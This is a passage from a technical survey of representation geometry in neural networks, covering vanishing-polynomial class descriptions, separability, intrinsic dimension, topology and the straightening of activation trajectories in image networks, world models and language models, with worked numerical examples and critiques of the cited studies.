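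Vanishing polynomials are expected even before retraining, because any finite sample has some. In 128 variables there are 8,385 monomials of degree at most 2. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so at least 3,385 linearly independent polynomials of degree at most 2 are exactly zero on all of them, whatever the shape of the class. For a CIFAR-100 class, which has 500 images, the number is at least 7,885. Fitting to random subsets of the images raises both minimums.

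The test accuracies are somewhat informative because they come from images not used in the fit. Polynomials that had only memorized the training activations would be useless on new images unless retraining had repaired them. Since retraining could have repaired them, a high accuracy doesn't show how well the original polynomials described the classes.

Pelleriti and colleagues also prove a bound on the VI-Net's classification error, which can be tighter than the full network's bound if certain products of weight norms are small enough. This result also concerns labels, and it would hold even if the polynomials vanished nowhere.

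### Polynomials that vanish because they are small

Whether a polynomial vanishes within a tolerance depends on the scale of its coefficients, which does not affect whether it vanishes exactly. If a polynomial takes the value 0.2 at some point and the tolerance is 0.1, halving its coefficients makes it pass without moving its zeros. Kera and Hasegawa (2019), in *Spurious Vanishing Problem in Approximate Vanishing Ideal*, point out that any polynomial can be made to vanish approximately this way. Conversely, a polynomial that fits the data well can fail because its coefficients are large. *Gradient Boosts the Approximate Vanishing Ideal* (2019) describes spurious vanishing as a case where a polynomial's value at a point is near zero because the polynomial is close to the zero polynomial, even though the point is not close to its roots.

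To fix this, Kera and Hasegawa scale every polynomial so that its squared coefficients sum to 1 before comparing its values with the tolerance. They tested this on vanishing component analysis, the classification method mentioned earlier. Without the scaling, coefficients grew and shrank so much during the computation that some polynomials passed only because their coefficients were small, and others failed only because their coefficients were large. With the scaling, both problems disappeared and classification accuracy rose.

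The algorithms behind the VI-Net instead require a polynomial's leading coefficient to be 1, as stated in *Approximate Vanishing Ideal Computations at Scale*. This rules out making a polynomial approximately vanish by shrinking its coefficients, but small data values can have the same effect. For example, if every coordinate lies between −0.4 and 0.4, the monomial xyz never exceeds 0.064 in absolute value, so it counts as approximately vanishing at a tolerance of 0.1 even if the points fill the whole cube.

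### Fewer polynomials in later layers

Pelleriti and colleagues report how many monomials and polynomials the search produced at each cut. The last column here is the number of polynomials divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Layers removed | Monomials | Polynomials | Polynomials per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5% | 8,386 | 53,132 | 5,313 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.3% | 4,462 | 14,297 | 1,430 |
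| CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 1,561 | 4,346 | 435 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 167 | 1,319 | 132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7% | 130 | 1,280 | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 7,625 | 188,743 | 1,887 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.1% | 5,196 | 53,675 | 537 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.9% | 1,990 | 30,004 | 300 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.1% | 196 | 12,978 | 130 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.1% | 237 | 12,997 | 130 |

The counts fall steeply towards the output, apart from a small rise at the last CIFAR-100 cut. Pelleriti and colleagues attribute the fall to intrinsic dimension, which is higher in earlier layers and so requires more monomials.

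The classes may have simpler equations in later layers because each coordinate there is nearly constant within a class. This is an inference from the counts, not a finding of the paper. With few layers removed, the CIFAR-10 search found exactly 128 polynomials per class, one for each coordinate, as it would if every coordinate were nearly constant within each class. Each polynomial would then have the form xᵢ − c, where c is about the class's average for that coordinate. These polynomials need only 129 monomials (the constant and the 128 coordinates), one fewer than the 130 in the table. The weighted sum of the absolute values |xᵢ − c| is a kind of distance from the class average. So near the output, the VI-Net may simply be comparing an image's distances from the ten class averages, as one would expect if the network is approaching neural collapse.

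The largest count, 8,386, is one more than the number of monomials of degree at most 2, so the search at the earliest cut may have used every square and every product of two coordinates, and nothing of higher degree. If so, the limit of degree 5 made no difference.

Random noise could produce the same pattern. Suppose the tolerance applies to a polynomial's mean squared value, and that each coordinate varies within a class as independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

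- If σ is below 0.32, its square is below 0.1, so every coordinate counts as constant. The search returns 128 polynomials of degree 1.
- If σ is between 0.32 and 0.47, no coordinate counts as constant. But the product of two centred coordinates has mean square σ⁴, which is below 0.05, and a centred square minus its average has mean square 2σ⁴, which is below 0.1. Every polynomial of degree 2 in the search therefore passes, and the search stops there.

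Shrinking a cloud of noise from σ = 0.4 to σ = 0.3 would thus reduce the number of monomials from 8,385 to 129 without changing the cloud's shape. If the tolerance applies to the root mean square instead, the same drop happens at smaller values of σ. The tanh rescaling could also contribute, since it reduces the spread of a class by pushing large values together.

The rescaling also changes the degree. If two features satisfy y = 2x, then u = tanh x and v = tanh 2x satisfy v(1 + u²) = 2u, so a line becomes a curve of degree 3. If instead y = √2 x, the rescaled curve has no polynomial equation. So even a correct fit to the rescaled features would not give the degree of the curve in the original activations.

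### What a decisive test would require

Pelleriti and colleagues caution that their polynomials may fail to capture classes that overlap heavily or have high intrinsic dimension. They tested only convolutional image classifiers and suggest transformers for future work. No transformer version appears to have been published as of October 2026.

The closest later papers address other questions. *Gradient-Weighted, Data-Driven Normalization for Approximate Border Bases* (2025), which cites the VI-Net paper, is about how to scale the polynomials. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) builds polynomials for each class from the binary activation patterns of a network's hidden layers. Every set of binary patterns is the solution set of some polynomials over the two-element field, so the existence of such polynomials is no evidence about the shape of the real-valued activations.

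A direct test would fit the polynomials to the activations of some images of a class, freeze the coefficients, and measure how far the activations of other images of that class lie from the solution set. None of these images should be in the network's training set, because training may have pulled the activations of those images closer together than the activations of new ones.

The choice of distance matters because a polynomial's value can easily be small. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) uses the average squared distance from the data to an algebraic set of fixed dimension and bounded degree. It proves that an algorithm can decide, with high probability and from finitely many samples, between two cases: some set of degree at most 2d comes within 3ε/2 of the data on this measure, or every set of degree at most d is more than ε/2 away. Both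 can be true, and then either answer is acceptable. The paper does not construct the algorithm, and the constants in its sample bound depend on the number of coordinates, so the theorem is not yet a usable test for a layer of a network.

For a single polynomial p, |p| divided by the length of its gradient is a practical approximation of the distance to the nearest zero. At (1.2, 0), the circle's polynomial x² + y² − 1 has the value 0.44 and a gradient of length 2.4, so the estimate is 0.18, close to the true distance of 0.2. Rescaling the polynomial does not change the estimate. The estimate is unreliable near singular points, where the gradient vanishes.

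The distances then need to be divided by the spread of the class, to correct for its size, and compared with two baselines. The first is an affine subspace of the same dimension fitted to the same images, which would show whether the curved equations add anything. The second is the same procedure repeated on random groups of images drawn from all classes, which would show how well polynomials fit images that share no concept. Images from other classes should also lie clearly farther from the solution set than the held-out images do.

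CIFAR-10 is large enough for a modest version of this. With 50 coordinates there are 1,326 monomials of degree at most 2, so one could train the network on half of each class's 5,000 images, fit the polynomials to 2,000 of the rest, and test them on the remaining 500. Noise would still bias the fitted coefficients. González-Sanz and colleagues propose accepting every point where each fitted polynomial has absolute value at most a threshold λ, which gives a band around the solution set. For a network's activations, one would have to choose λ on separate images. If the band were nearly as wide as the class itself, the polynomials would have failed to describe the class.

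## Measurements across depth in image networks

The number of polynomials that Pelleriti and colleagues needed fell towards the output. This fits a popular idea that an image network gradually "untangles" its classes, but people use that word for at least four different changes between one layer and a later one:

- A flat boundary becomes able to separate the classes.
- The intrinsic dimension of the concept sets falls.
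- Their topology becomes simpler, with fewer separate pieces and holes.
- The path that activations trace as the input changes becomes straighter.

Only the last of these is straightening, and the others can happen without it. No line in the plane separates the two concentric circles from the previous section, which have radii 1 and 2. If a layer adds a third coordinate equal to x² + y², the circles move to heights 1 and 4, and the plane at height 2.5 separates them. Each is still a circle of the same size, with intrinsic dimension 1 and one hole. Conversely, two line segments that cross are straight, but no flat boundary separates them.

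### Separability

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured how easily flat boundaries separate classes in AlexNet and VGG-16, two classifiers trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Their measure is capacity, the largest number of classes per neuron that a flat boundary can reliably sort into two random groups. Capacity is at most 2, and its minimum is 2/M, which occurs when each class is M unrelated points. With 1,000 images per class, the minimum is 0.002, or about 8 classes in a layer of 4,096 neurons.

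At the pixel level, real classes had a capacity no higher than this minimum. In the last layers, their capacity was about ten times higher, which would correspond to about 80 classes in the same layer. Most of the gain came late in the network. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the gain.

Cohen and colleagues trace the gain to two properties of each class, its effective dimension and its effective radius. They calculate both from the points in the class that determine the position of the separating boundary. For the highest-scoring tenth of each class's images, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in AlexNet's early layers to about 20 in its last feature layer. The radius, measured relative to the distance between class centres, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8.

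They also shifted or sheared single photographs by continuously varying amounts, which gave sets of images with known latent variables. For the strongest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

These measurements cannot detect curvature. A flat boundary that separates two sets also separates their convex hulls, the sets with all hollows and holes filled in. A circle and the solid disk inside it therefore have the same capacity, effective dimension and effective radius. If a network bent a flat disk's rim upwards without changing how far it extends, the capacity could change, but nobody could tell from capacity alone that bending caused the change.

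### Interpolation in deep layers

An older test checks whether the point halfway between two activations corresponds to a plausible image, as it should if the concept set is flat and has no gaps. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) applied this test to handwritten digits and photographs of faces. They used deep belief networks and contractive autoencoders, each with two hidden layers. Both kinds of network learn from unlabelled images and can turn an activation back into an image.

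Bengio and colleagues averaged pairs of face images, using either their pixels or their second-layer activations. When they paired a face with its 200th nearest neighbour, averaging the pixels could produce two overlapping mouths, while averaging the second-layer activations produced one. The layers gave equally good results when they paired a face with its nearest neighbour. A likelihood score over many such midpoints, with neighbours up to the 500th, was also better for the deeper layer. They concluded that deeper layers unfold the manifold.

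Another of their experiments suggests that the decoder may instead turn a large region around the data into plausible images, including points that no real image would produce. When they added random noise to the activations rather than moving towards a neighbour, the deeper layer again gave more plausible images. If so, a plausible image at the midpoint is not evidence that the set of real activations is flat. When they interpolated between different digits in the second layer, the image almost jumped from one digit to the other, so equal steps in the activation did not produce equal changes in the image.

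Straight lines do not always work in learned representations either, as Goodfire found with its model of the car in the valley.

### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter on a plane, about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, and a share 2⁻ᵈ in d dimensions. The method works on curved sets because it uses only very short distances.

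They applied it to 14 ImageNet classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven categories. The estimated dimension of a category rose and then fell with depth. In most networks it peaked between 100 and 120, at 20% to 40% of the depth, although the method underestimates dimensions above about 20. In the last hidden layer, about 2,000 images from all categories together had a dimension between 12 (ResNet-152) and 25 (AlexNet). Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error rate.

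The rise in estimated dimension cannot be a real increase, because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, and a linear map cannot turn a surface into a solid. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains that the estimate can still rise because a finite sample looks one-dimensional when one direction of variation is far larger than the rest, and a layer that shrinks that direction makes the others detectable. For example, 500 points on a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide are mostly too far apart for the width to affect the estimate until a layer shrinks the length.

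Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They brightened all the pixels of each handwritten digit by the same amount, chosen at random for each image. The estimated dimension of the images dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images showed the rise and fall, which did not appear with the original digits.

The later fall in dimension depends on what the network learns. The dimension stayed nearly flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16. A network trained on digits with shuffled labels fitted its training set perfectly, but its dimension grew in the second half of the network.

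Ansuini and colleagues tested whether the low-dimensional sets were also flat by counting the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. Representations in the last hidden layer of VGG-16 required about 200 components, although their intrinsic dimension was about 18. They conclude that networks reduce the dimension of these sets without necessarily flattening them.

The gap rules out a single flat subspace of 18 dimensions, but it does not prove that the set is a smooth curved manifold. Suppose a class consisted of 200 straight segments of equal length, all centred on the origin and perpendicular to one another. Its intrinsic dimension would be 1, yet capturing 90% of the variance would take 180 components, even though no segment bends. This set is a stratified space with a singular point where the segments meet. Distinguishing it from a curved surface requires testing the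 manifold assumption itself.

### Pieces and holes

Topology describes a set by features that don't change when the set is stretched or bent. The Betti numbers count these features. The first is the number of separate pieces, the second is the number of loops around a hole, and the third is the number of enclosed cavities. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) tracked these numbers through the layers of trained classifiers.

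A continuous map with a continuous inverse cannot change any Betti number. If it joined two pieces into one, its inverse would have to split them, which a continuous map cannot do. A network can therefore simplify the topology of a class only by mapping different inputs to the same point. ReLU, for example, maps the unit circle centred at (−1, 0) to the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which has no hole. The first coordinate is never positive on this circle, so ReLU sets it to 0 everywhere.

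Naitzat and colleagues used three synthetic classes with known topology. One had nine separate pieces, another had nine pieces with a loop in each, and the third had nine pieces that each enclosed a cavity. The networks classified them almost perfectly, and the Betti numbers decreased across the layers. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) adds that narrow layers simplified the topology faster than wide ones, and that the topology of real datasets simplified similarly.

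Researchers must estimate Betti numbers from points, usually by joining all points closer than a chosen distance. Suppose two pieces are 1 apart and the chosen distance is 0.3. If a layer shrinks everything tenfold, the pieces are 0.1 apart and the method counts them as one, although the layer has merged nothing. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment on smaller samples and again found that the estimated numbers fell rapidly. It then calculated which inputs the network actually merges, and by that measure the topology changed much more gradually. The early layers mostly twist the sets so that their holes and gaps are hard to detect.

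### How to measure straightness

To measure straightness, one needs inputs in a definite order, such as the frames of a video. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the activations at one layer for successive frames. The difference vectors are v₁ = x₂ − x₁, v₂ = x₃ − x₂ and so on, and the curvature at each step is the angle between one difference vector and the next:

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ).

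For the three points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the curvature is 90 degrees. If the second step continued in the same direction as the first, the curvature would be 0 degrees, and if it went straight back, 180. The curvature of a whole video is the average of these angles. A video of 11 frames has ten difference vectors and nine angles.

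This quantity differs from the curvature of a smooth curve, which is defined at a point. On a smooth curve, the angles shrink towards zero as the frames get closer together. They don't shrink for the images of the moving edge described earlier, whose path turns through 90 degrees at any frame rate.

Small fluctuations unrelated to the movement also increase the angle. Suppose the activation moves steadily along a straight line with steps of length s, and each frame adds an independent random displacement of typical length σ. In a space of many dimensions, the cosine of the angle is then about

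(s² − σ²)/(s² + 2σ²).

The angle is 60 degrees if σ is half of s, 90 degrees if they are equal, and close to 120 degrees if σ is much larger than s. A series of unrelated images that are all equally far apart also gives 120 degrees. Doubling the frame rate halves s and leaves σ unchanged, so it can raise the curvature from 60 to 90 degrees even though the underlying movement is straight.

### What random layers do to a path

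Poole and colleagues reported in 2016 that random networks can increase curvature with depth. A simple case shows why. Place 12 points evenly around a circle, so that the path turns by 30 degrees at each one, and pass them through very wide ReLU layers with random Gaussian weights and no biases. If two activations of equal length have an angle θ between them before such a layer, the cosine of the angle between them afterwards is

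(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Computing the difference vectors from this formula gives a turning angle of 50 degrees after one layer, 61 after two and 69 after three. The angle approaches 120 degrees as more layers are added.

Random layers bend paths by making the distances between points more equal. On a straight path, points two steps apart are twice as far from each other as neighbours are. Each random layer reduces this ratio, which reaches 1 when the path turns 120 degrees at each point. This can happen without any loss of information about the points' order. Depth alone therefore tends to bend paths, at least in networks of this kind, and a network that straightens them must have learned to do so.

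### Natural videos in networks trained on photographs

The best-known evidence for straightening comes from a 2019 study of human perception. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli used experiments to infer how strongly the path of a natural video curves in perception, and found it straighter than the path of the pixels. They suggested that straight paths help the visual system predict what comes next. They also found that AlexNet trained on ImageNet did not straighten the same videos.

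Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, extended this to many more networks. They used the same 12 greyscale videos, each 11 frames long, of scenes such as rippling water and a person walking through a crowd. For each network, they compared the curvature at every layer with that of the pixels.

| Network | Training | Curvature at the output, compared with the pixels |
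|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classification | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial classification | Lower |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary classification | Higher |
| Vision transformer | DINO, without labels | Higher |
| Segmentation networks | Ordinary or adversarial | Higher |
| PredNet | Predicting the next video frame | About the same |

Adversarial training teaches a network to label an image correctly even after an attacker has made the small change most likely to cause an error. Every classifier trained this way had lower output curvature than its ordinary counterpart, and most had outputs that were straighter than the pixels. Networks designed to tolerate image corruption or small shifts of position did not straighten the videos as adversarially trained ones did.

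In both vision transformers, curvature rose consistently through the layers. It would have fallen if ordinary training on photographs had made representations straighter with depth.

The formula for random fluctuations suggests a possible explanation, which Harrington and colleagues did not test. An object's position is of little use for classifying it, so a classifier may shrink the steady movement s. If its responses to irrelevant details shrink less, the ratio σ/s grows and so does the angle. A classifier approaching neural collapse would be an extreme case. Adversarial training specifically reduces responses to small changes, which lowers σ.

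One of their experiments fits this explanation. VOneNet starts with a fixed set of filters modelled on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area that processes vision, and then adds random noise. The filters straightened the videos' paths, but the noise raised their curvature far above that of the pixels. Removing the noise lowered the curvature, although the later trained layers still bent the paths.

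Straighter paths also accompanied more stable predictions in one comparison. Harrington and colleagues showed videos from VGGSound, a collection unrelated to the networks' training images, to an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had straighter paths, and its probability for the correct label varied less from frame to frame.

But forcing a network's representations to be straighter can make it worse at its task. Training a PredNet with a penalty on the curvature of one of its layers made that layer much straighter but raised the mean squared error of the predicted frames from 0.0069 to 0.0098. Copying the previous frame gives an error of 0.0212.

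The study's main weakness is that most of its comparisons rely on 12 short videos. Its networks are also several years old.

### Current encoders and world models

Newer image encoders still produce very jagged paths. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, measured turning angles in four networks trained on still images. Their purpose was to detect videos that violate physics, such as a ball passing through a wall, so they compared 650 pairs of rendered videos in which one was plausible and the other was not. Converted to degrees, the average angles at selected layers were:

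| Network and layer | Plausible video | Implausible video |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, layer 18 | 102° | 105° |
| CORnet-S, V1 layer | 91° | 98° |
| VOneNet, V1 layer | 116° | 117° |

DINOv3 is a large self-supervised transformer released in 2025, and CORnet-S is a recurrent network modelled on the visual system. The implausible videos had a higher average angle than the plausible ones at every layer of all four networks. Internò and colleagues describe this as straightening of the plausible videos relative to the implausible ones. They report that the gap grows with depth in DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, from 0.14 standard deviations in the first layer to 0.37. The paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which layer of CORnet-S has the largest gap.

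The gap can grow even if the paths become more curved at every layer, as long as the implausible ones bend more. Internò and colleagues do not compare the angles with those of the pixels, so their results do not show whether the networks straighten the paths at all. The paths are still far from straight, since every angle is above 90 degrees, which means that the typical step partly reverses the one before. If the underlying movement were a straight line, an angle of 116 degrees would require random displacements about three and a half times as long as the steady steps.

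*Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) also found highly jagged paths for DINOv2, measuring curvature over the first 50 frames of real videos from the DAVIS collection. Paths were also highly jagged for another encoder, CropMAE, but smooth for the paper's own encoder, CroBo, which compresses what is where in a scene into a single token.

World models behave differently. A world model encodes each video frame as an activation and learns to predict the next activation, often given an action such as a robot's movement. *LeWorldModel* (2026) measured the straightness of the paths formed by successive activations while such a model trained on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. The paths became straighter during training, although the objective didn't directly reward straightness. They ended up substantially straighter than those of PLDM, an earlier model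 whose objective explicitly encourages successive activations to change smoothly.

Prediction plausibly explains this, because if the activation moves along a straight line at constant speed, the next one is 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, which even a linear predictor can learn. But a predictor can be nonlinear, so prediction does not require straight paths. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) changed only how LeWorldModel's training objective keeps activations spread out, and its paths were straighter than LeWorldModel's on PushT and on a cube-moving task.

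Researchers can also train for straightness directly. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) adds a penalty on curvature to a world model's objective. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) gives this penalty as the average of 1 − cos cₜ, which is 0 for a straight path, 1 for a right-angled turn and 2 for a complete reversal. Adding the penalty to LeWorldModel lowered the curvature further and improved planning. The improvement was clearer on the cube task and a task of moving between two rooms than on PushT, where the model's paths had already straightened without the penalty.

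These results come from simple simulated tasks. They also track only one layer, the encoder's output, during training, so they are evidence about how training objectives affect representations, not about how representations change from one layer to the next.

### Depth, objective or data

The clearest comparison is between Harrington and colleagues' two versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. In one version, natural videos follow more curved paths than they do in pixel space, while in the other they follow straighter ones. Depth cannot explain the difference, because both versions have the same layers in the same order.

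Adversarial training lowered the curvature of paths only slightly in segmentation networks, which label every pixel and so must track each movement. The paths stayed more curved than they were in pixel space. The training objective therefore has a large influence on curvature. Training a classifier to ignore small changes, or a world model to predict its own next activation, favors straight paths. Ordinary classifier training does not, because a flat boundary can separate classes even when their members lie on badly crumpled sets.

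The data matter as well, because no network can straighten every path. The map (x, y) → (x, y − x²) turns the parabola y = x² into a straight line, but it also turns the straight line y = 0 into a parabola. Any invertible map that straightens a curved path must bend some straight one. If it kept every line straight, its inverse would too, but the inverse has to turn the straightened path back into the curved one.

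Human vision shows the same trade-off. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes artificial videos that fade from the first frame of a natural video to its last. The pixels follow a straight path, but its curvature typically increased in the perceptual experiments. A visual system adapted to how real scenes move need not keep the path of a fade straight. For the same reason, a network that straightens the path of a walking person may bend the path of a dog turning on the spot if its training data contained few examples of turning.

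## Measurements across depth in language models

A sentence is the closest thing a language model has to a video. At each layer the model computes one activation per token, and joining the activations of successive tokens gives a path. Researchers can average the path's turning angles, as they do for video frames. Several studies have found that these paths get straighter towards the middle of the network. This does not show that concepts get flatter, because the path of a sentence is different from the set of activations that represent a concept.

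### A sentence is not a concept

The path for "The meeting is on Tuesday" connects the activations at its five words. The concept set for Tuesday contains one point from that path and points from thousands of other sentences. Sentence paths therefore mostly cut across concept sets instead of running along them.

Suppose an activation has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, t), where t is the token's position and θ is the time of year the sentence is about. Each sentence then traces a straight line, but the activations at the fifth token form a circle across sentences. Conversely, a path around an equilateral triangle turns by 120 degrees at each corner, although all its points lie in a plane.

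Words cannot be sampled more finely the way video frames can, so the angles never approach the curvature of an underlying smooth curve, even if one exists.

### Straighter paths in the middle layers

*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) measured the curvature of the paths that 8,408 English sentences trace through the representations of five models of the GPT-2 family, with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, the average curvature fell between the first layer and the middle of the 48 layers, by roughly 10 degrees according to the paper's charts. After that, some paths stayed about as straight, while others bent back towards their initial curvature. An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone does not straighten paths.

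Larger models straightened the paths more, with the drop in curvature growing roughly as the logarithm of the parameter count. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained four versions of a 12-layer model, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The 1-million-word version barely straightened the paths, the 10-million and 100-million versions straightened them progressively more, and the 1-billion version did no better than the 100-million one. These results compare each layer with the same model's first layer. Absolute curvature kept falling with more data, so the paths in the first layer must have become straighter too.

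In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it add seven more, choosing the most probable token each time. From about layer 7 onwards, these continuations had straighter paths than the human-written ones. The researchers consider this perhaps their most direct evidence that the model uses straight paths to predict. But the result may reflect how predictable the text is. Always choosing the most probable token produces bland text (their example continues "He is a" with "very good player, he is a"), and human sentences with more predictable words also had straighter paths in the middle layers.

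### How straight is "straighter"?

Straight paths have been proposed to help a model predict the next activation by linear extrapolation. The measured angles are too large for the simplest version, which repeats the last step. Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots of individual sentences show angles of roughly 100 to 130 degrees, even in layer 20. If all steps have equal length and the path turns by an angle c, repeating the last step misses the next activation by 2 sin(c/2) step lengths, which is 1.64 at 110 degrees. Predicting no movement misses by 1 step length, so repeating the last step is more accurate only when the angle is below 60 degrees. A weighted sum of several earlier activations could do better, but it doesn't need a straight path.

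The angle can also fall by 10 degrees without any straight movement. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part specific to the current word, which changes completely from token to token, and a part that summarizes the context, which takes one step in a random direction per token. The word-specific parts alone give an angle of 120 degrees. If the context steps are as long as the word-specific parts, the angle is 109 degrees, even though the path has no direction to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge a similar possibility, that models represent slowly changing information about context because it helps them predict language, and that paths become straighter only as a side effect.

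*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) looked for a link between curvature and what the model predicts. In GPT-2 XL, the paths were straightest around layer 23. Pythia-2.8B, which has a different architecture and training data, showed the same pattern. In its earliest saved checkpoints, curvature was high and almost the same in every layer. A clear drop in the early and middle layers appeared about 0.7% of the way through training.

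They then compared the curvature over the last few tokens with the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for about 2% of the variation in entropy.

King and colleagues also moved single activations by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. Changes in curvature were associated with changes in entropy when the moves lay along the main directions of the path, but not when they were in other directions, even after correcting for the size of the change in curvature. They conclude that the path's curvature influences the model's uncertainty. However, the lack of a reliable effect from equally large curvature changes in other directions is evidence against curvature itself being the cause. Moving an activation along the path may instead affect uncertainty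 by changing what the activation encodes about recent words.

Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained some small models with a reward for straight paths in two middle layers, and others with a reward for bent paths. The models' uncertainty shifted slightly in the expected direction, but all of them predicted held-out text about equally well. If the straightness of the paths limited prediction, the models rewarded for bent paths should have done worse.

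### What context changes

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on Gemma-2-27B, which is about 17 times the size of GPT-2 XL. On 600 narrative passages, straightening increased from the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 and then declined. Shuffling the tokens within each passage greatly reduced straightening, so it depends on word order, not just on which words occur.

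They also tested whether paths straighten as the model learns from its prompt. They placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and wrote texts that recorded random walks between neighbouring words. With up to 1,024 tokens of context, the model learned which words were neighbours, and new five-token walks followed straighter paths in the middle layers than walks near the start of the text. The correlation between straightening and the scores the model gave to neighbouring words was 0.99, though across only five context lengths. Paths also straightened when any of four interchangeable words could stand for each grid position, even for word-to-word steps that the model had not seen before.

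A random walk on a grid is not straight, though. Away from the border, the next step is equally likely to go straight on, left, right or back, so the average angle between successive steps is 90 degrees even on a perfectly flat map of the grid. If the model's activations came to resemble such a map, the angle would fall from about 120 towards 90 degrees without any path being straight. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the walks spread over fewer dimensions as the context grew.

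Prompts made of worked examples gave a different result. In one task, each example named a country and then its capital. With more examples, the paths straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer. After the first example, they became less straight over the questions. They didn't change over the answers, even though the analysis used only prompts that Gemma answered correctly. In a riddle task, the paths became less straight over the answers. Gemma can therefore learn a task from its prompt without straightening its path over the answer.

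Averages over whole sentences can hide variation between tokens. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that straightening was concentrated at the last word of a sentence, where the estimated local dimension was also highest. A path can evidently be straight in a region that looks high-dimensional.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models use the two-nearest-neighbour method or a close variant. Ansuini and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers. For each activation, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

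Imagine a ball around the activation that reaches exactly to the second neighbour. If the points are evenly spread within a d-dimensional set, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. A ball with 1/m of the radius has m⁻ᵈ of the volume, so μ exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. The average of ln μ is then 1/d, which gives the estimate for n points:

d = n / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μₙ).

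Here it is applied to five points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 11:

| Position | r₁ | r₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.916 |
| 11 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.336 |

The logarithms add up to 4.14, and 5/4.14 is about 1.2, close to the true dimension of 1. In 20 dimensions the typical ratio is only 1.035, so the estimate depends on distances that differ by a few percent.

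Noise larger than the gaps between points raises the estimated dimension. For example, 1,000 points spaced evenly along a curve of length 10 are about 0.01 apart. Noise of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves every point by about 0.64. The noise then largely determines which points are nearest, and the estimate comes out far above the curve's true dimension of 1.

Sparse sampling usually lowers the estimate of intrinsic dimension. With 1,800 points spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically about two thirds of the way to the edge. The method assumes constant density out to the second neighbour, which here means across most of the set. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour would take about a million times as many points. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that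 the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension.

A few dominant coordinates also lower the estimate, as in the earlier example of the long, narrow strip. A coordinate that is large but constant has no effect, because subtracting two activations cancels it.

### A peak in estimated dimension

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues mainly studied transformers that process sequences other than text. ESM-2 reads proteins as strings of amino acids, and Image GPT reads pictures as strings of colours. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations over each sequence to get one point per protein or picture.

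In ESM-2, the estimate peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch of layers before rising again near the output. In Image GPT, the estimate peaked at 25 to 32 and fell to 22 at about 40% of the network's depth, and the two larger versions had a second, lower peak in later layers. Information about the kind of protein or picture was clearest where the estimate was low after the first peak. In both networks, the peak formed early in training, and the drop in the layers after it developed later in training.

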